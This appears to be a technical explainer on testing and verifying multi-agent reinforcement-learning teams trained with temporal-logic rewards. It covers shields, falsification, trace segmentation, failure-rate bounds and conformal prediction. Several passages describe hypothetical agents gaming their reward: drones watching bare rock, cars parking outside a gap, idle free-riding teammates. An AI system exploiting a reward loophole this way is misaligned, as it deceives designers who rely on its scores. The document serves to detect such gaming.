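A shield of this kind can enforce a rule that something must never happen, but not a rule that something must eventually happen. If a drone must reach a site but has no deadline, it can always arrive later, so no finite run breaks the rule and the monitor has no grounds for blocking any action. A deadline changes this in principle, because a run breaks "reach the site within 60 seconds" if the drone has not arrived when the time is up. A shield could enforce that rule only if the drone could always arrive in time, whatever the wind and the other agents did.

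Standing still often satisfies a "never" rule, so shields can also cause deadlock. The two robots at the doorway stay safe if both wait forever. Barrier functions can have the same effect. If two drones meet head-on in a narrow gap, the safe input closest to "fly forward" may be "hover" for both, so neither gets through. A reward for reaching the other side helps only if the shields allow one drone to back away.

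A shield also protects only against dangers that its formula and model describe. A shield that keeps drones 2 metres apart won't stop a team from pointing its cameras at rock instead of looking for fires. It can't enforce even the 2-metre rule if a drone's detector misses a neighbour.

A policy trained with a shield can also come to rely on it. In Wang and colleagues' algorithm, the reward depends on the corrected action, not the one the policy proposed. A policy that keeps driving at the car in front therefore loses no reward for proposing to do so, and it may never experience a crash. If the shield later fails, or the policy runs on a car without one, the policy may not have learned to brake. The designer could subtract a penalty each time the shield intervenes, but would then have another weight to choose. Wang and colleagues did not test any of their shield-trained policies without the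 shield, so their results can't show how much their cars relied on it.

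## How can one tell whether a trained team is gaming its reward?

A team that games its reward also gets a high return, so one can't detect gaming from the return alone. Wang and colleagues compared all their methods by return under the STL reward, on which only their own method had trained. They argued that this return measures how well the agents learned to fulfil the designer's goals. That is true only if the reward captures those goals, which the evaluation needs to check. For example, cars that parked outside the gap could have scored as successes.

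Their collision rate is more informative, because the designer cares about avoiding collisions regardless of the reward. The two measures can also rank algorithms differently. With six cars, the baseline MAPPO had a higher return than MAA2C (27,617 against 24,169) but fewer collision-free episodes (64% against 68%), though both gaps are too small to show which algorithm is better. The collision rate was not independent of training either, because both the STL reward and the hand-written one discouraged collisions.

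In the three-car test with the STL reward, the first car had an average return of 1,470, while the other two averaged 3,578 and 3,699. The first car also had the lowest return under every other method, so its starting position may explain part of the gap. It might also have waited while the others drove through. Each car's waiting time would help to show whether this happened, but Wang and colleagues do not report it.

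### What to report

The basic measure is the satisfaction rate over many test runs. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner report it for every method they compare, including those trained on other rewards.

An evaluation should also report the result for each requirement separately, along with how often its "if" part came true. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025), which trains a motion planner for ships, plots four curves: the total reward, the reward for reaching the goal, the ratio of non-vacuous encounters, and rule compliance in non-vacuous cases. These show whether a ship obeys the traffic rules when it meets other ships or just meets fewer of them.

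The designer should hold some measures out of training, such as the share of fires the wildfire team finds and the area burnt before the first drone arrives. A measure is also no longer held out once the designer uses it to choose between policies. If the designer trains twenty teams and keeps the one that finds the most fires, that team's score is partly luck, so the final test should use fresh runs.

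Finally, the tester can remove or replace a teammate. Suppose a team of three drones satisfies "at least one drone reaches the site" in 96% of runs. Removing either drone 1 or drone 2 lowers the rate to 80%, but removing drone 3 leaves it at 96%, so drone 3 adds nothing to the satisfaction rate. If two drones always watch the same valley, removing just one has no effect and both look idle, so the tester should also remove drones in pairs. Replacing a teammate with one from a different training run can reveal agents that succeed only with their usual partner. Qu and colleagues exposed their free-riders this way.

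### Searching for failures

Random test runs mostly sample ordinary conditions. If a failure occurs in one run out of 10,000, 300 random runs have a 97% chance of missing it. Falsification is a deliberate search for such failures. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines the problem as finding a starting state and an input signal that make a simulated system violate a given STL formula. In one of its examples, a vehicle always starts at rest, and the search varies only the throttle and brake. For a trained team, the policies would stay fixed while the search varied the drones' starting positions, the wind and where the fires start.

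Robustness guides the search, because a run with a small margin is probably close to a violation. Suppose the drones must always stay 2 metres apart. The program tries twenty random starting conditions, and the lowest robustness is 1.4. It then makes small changes to the conditions that gave 1.4 and gets 0.5. Further changes give −0.2, meaning two drones came within 1.8 metres of each other. The tester can replay this run to find out what went wrong.

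Robustness has kinks and many local minima because it is calculated with minimum and maximum rules, so testers commonly use heuristic search methods that don't need gradients. These methods can get stuck, and a search that finds no failure doesn't prove that the team is safe. Larger teams also have more conditions to search, and the starting positions of ten drones alone take 30 numbers. A search that finds a failure doesn't show how common it is, because the program looked specifically for bad conditions.

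Falsification also can't detect reward hacking by searching for violations of the training formula, because a team that exploits a loophole satisfies that formula. The team that looks only at bare rock, for example, satisfies the fire formula wherever the fires start. The tester needs a second formula that the team did not train on, such as "whenever a fire is burning, two drones arrive within ten minutes". The team would violate this formula in almost any fire.

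### Finding the weak subtask

A negative robustness score shows that a run failed but not which part of the task went wrong. Trace segmentation divides a run into stretches, matches them to subtasks and scores each one. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner use it on their temporal behaviour trees. For "first A, then B", the algorithm tries every point where the run could be cut in two. For each cut, it scores A on the stretch before and B on the stretch after, and takes the lower score. It keeps the cut for which this lower score is highest.

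Suppose a drone must come within 1 metre of site A and then within 1 metre of site B. Each margin below is 1 minus the drone's distance from the site in metres.

| Step | Margin at A | Margin at B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −9 |
| 2 | −1 | −7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −5 |
| 4 | −2 | −3 |
| 5 | −5 | −0.5 |

A cut after step 2 gives min(−1, −0.5) = −1. A cut after step 3 gives min(0.6, −0.5) = −0.5, and no other cut gives a higher value. The drone therefore reached A with 0.6 metres to spare and missed B by 0.5 metres, so B is the bottleneck.

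Averaged over many runs, these scores show how well a policy handles each subtask. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner used them to examine their 20 policies for reaching a target while avoiding hazards. Twelve of the policies succeeded in fewer than 90% of test runs. For all twelve, avoiding the hazard was the most common bottleneck, and reaching the target also contributed to the failures of six.

Their training method uses the same diagnosis. When learning stalls, it can temporarily switch the reward to the weakest subtask. Turning this feature off lowered the average satisfaction rate only from 64% to 60%, well within the variation between training runs. The effect may be small partly because the feature never selects a safety subtask, although safety was the usual bottleneck.

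Separate scores would expose the parked car in the traffic jam example, because its score for reaching the destination is strongly negative. They could also expose an idle drone, because each drone's subtask has its own score even when the specification requires only that "at least one of three drones reaches the site". Krsmanović and Finkbeiner tested only single agents, and they note that segmentation can require a lot of computation for long runs. Segmentation also can't detect a loophole in the specification, because a team that exploits one can score well on every subtask.

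### Bounding the failure rate

Statistical verification treats the team and its simulator as a black box. The tester runs the team many times under randomly drawn conditions and counts the violations. Suppose 300 independent runs show none. If the true failure rate were q, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If a team completes 300 runs without a violation, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, 300 clean runs would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs; it is 9.5% for 30 runs and 0.1% for 3,000.

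*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives a more general rule. After N runs with k failures, the probability that a new run is safe follows a beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure probability to about 1.6%.

The number of agents doesn't appear in these formulas, so 300 runs give the same bound for two drones as for fifty. That is a major advantage over symbolic verification, which analyzes a model of the system instead of sampling runs. According to *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems*, symbolic verification does not scale to learning-enabled teams. Garg and colleagues list changing networks and communication delays as further obstacles to verifying such teams.

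Conformal prediction uses sampled runs to bound a quantity, such as a prediction error or a robustness value. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) gives the standard rule. The tester sorts the errors from K runs from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (K + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The error in the next run will be at or below this value with probability at least 1 − ε. To apply the rule to STL, the tester can use the negative of the robustness as the error. With 99 runs and ε = 0.1, the position is 90, which gives the tenth-lowest robustness. If that robustness is 0.3, the next run has at least a 90% chance of satisfying the formula with a robustness of 0.3 or more.

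The rule requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and the next run comes from the same conditions. The 90% is also an average over all the sets of test runs the tester might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) guards against this by using a higher-ranked error as the threshold. With 300 runs and ε = 0.1, the standard rule takes the 271st-smallest error, while the paper takes the 278th, which gives 90% confidence that the particular set of runs provides the 90% guarantee.

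### What breaks the bound

Runs that depend on one another provide less information than the same number of independent runs. If ten drones fly together 30 times, the tester has 300 drone records but only 30 independent runs, because a gust or one drone's mistake can affect the whole team. If no flight has a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate per flight is 9.5%, not the 1% that 300 independent runs would give. Cherenson and Panagou account for this by giving each mission one score per robot type and counting missions instead of robots.

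Choosing a policy after seeing its test results also invalidates the bound. Suppose a designer trains twenty teams, each of which fails in 1.5% of runs. Each team has about a 1% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the twenty does is about 19%. If the designer reports only that team, the claimed 1% bound on its failure rate is wrong.

The bound can also be correct but irrelevant, because it covers only failures that the formula describes. A tester could correctly claim with 95% confidence that the team that looks at bare rock violates the fire formula in less than 1% of runs.

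The test runs have to come from the conditions in which the team will operate, including the weather, the terrain and the behaviour of other agents. *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems* describes unfamiliar situations as more likely and more severe in teams. This is partly because agents change one another's conditions.

### When agents react to one another

Binny and Dixit studied this effect in simulated vehicles that had to cross each other's paths. Each vehicle used a neural network to predict where the others would go, then planned a route around the predicted positions. Conformal prediction turned past prediction errors into a safety margin. But a vehicle that keeps a larger margin drives differently, and the others respond, so the past errors no longer represent the errors in the new situation.

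The experiment compared a single calibration on 1,000 recorded runs with four rounds of calibration on 250 runs each. In the four-round method, the vehicles used the latest margins while collecting new data. A third method also retrained the prediction network in each round. A prediction counts as missed if a vehicle's true position falls outside the predicted region. A run succeeds if the main vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds with no collisions.

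| Method | Missed, two vehicles (target 15%) | Success, two vehicles | Missed, three vehicles (target 10%) | Success, three vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calibration | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated calibration and retraining | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, only one used a safety margin, and a single calibration made it so cautious that it sometimes got stuck. When three vehicles all used margins, the same method missed four times as many predictions as its target allowed. It still had a success rate of 88.5%, so a tester who looked only at successes would not have noticed that the guarantee had failed.

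Repeating the calibration helped, but the version without retraining still missed slightly more than 10% of predictions in the three-vehicle test. When Binny and Dixit ran that version for more rounds, its margins began to change again. Their proof that the margins settle assumes that each change in the margins leads to a smaller change in the next round.

Cherenson and Panagou add an allowance for the shift instead. If q is the threshold from the latest missions, the new margin must satisfy

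new margin ≥ q + κ × |new margin − old margin|,

where κ is an upper limit on how much the errors can grow for each unit of change in the margin. Suppose there is one type of robot, the old margin is 1.5 and q is 1.0. If κ is 0.1, the margin can fall to about 1.05. If κ is 10, it can fall only to about 1.45, because a larger change might make the new errors exceed it.

They tested this on simulated teams of three ground robots and three drones that had to hold a formation while avoiding obstacles. κ was close to 10 for both types. The margins covered the errors in more than 90% of missions, as intended. Without the allowance, coverage fell below 90% and more robots hit obstacles. When each robot calibrated its margin without accounting for changes in the others' margins, the drones' coverage fell below 90% after the fifth round.

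The guarantee depends on κ being a true upper limit. In another test, with six drones sharing a load, Cherenson and Panagou derived κ from the drones' equations of motion and control rules. Deriving κ would be much harder for a large neural network policy. Both studies used hand-designed controllers, with learned models only for prediction, and none of the agents trained on an STL reward. Reinforcement learning can change a policy far more than a new safety margin does. Without a limit on the effect of that change, a tester has to collect another 300 runs each time the team is retrained.
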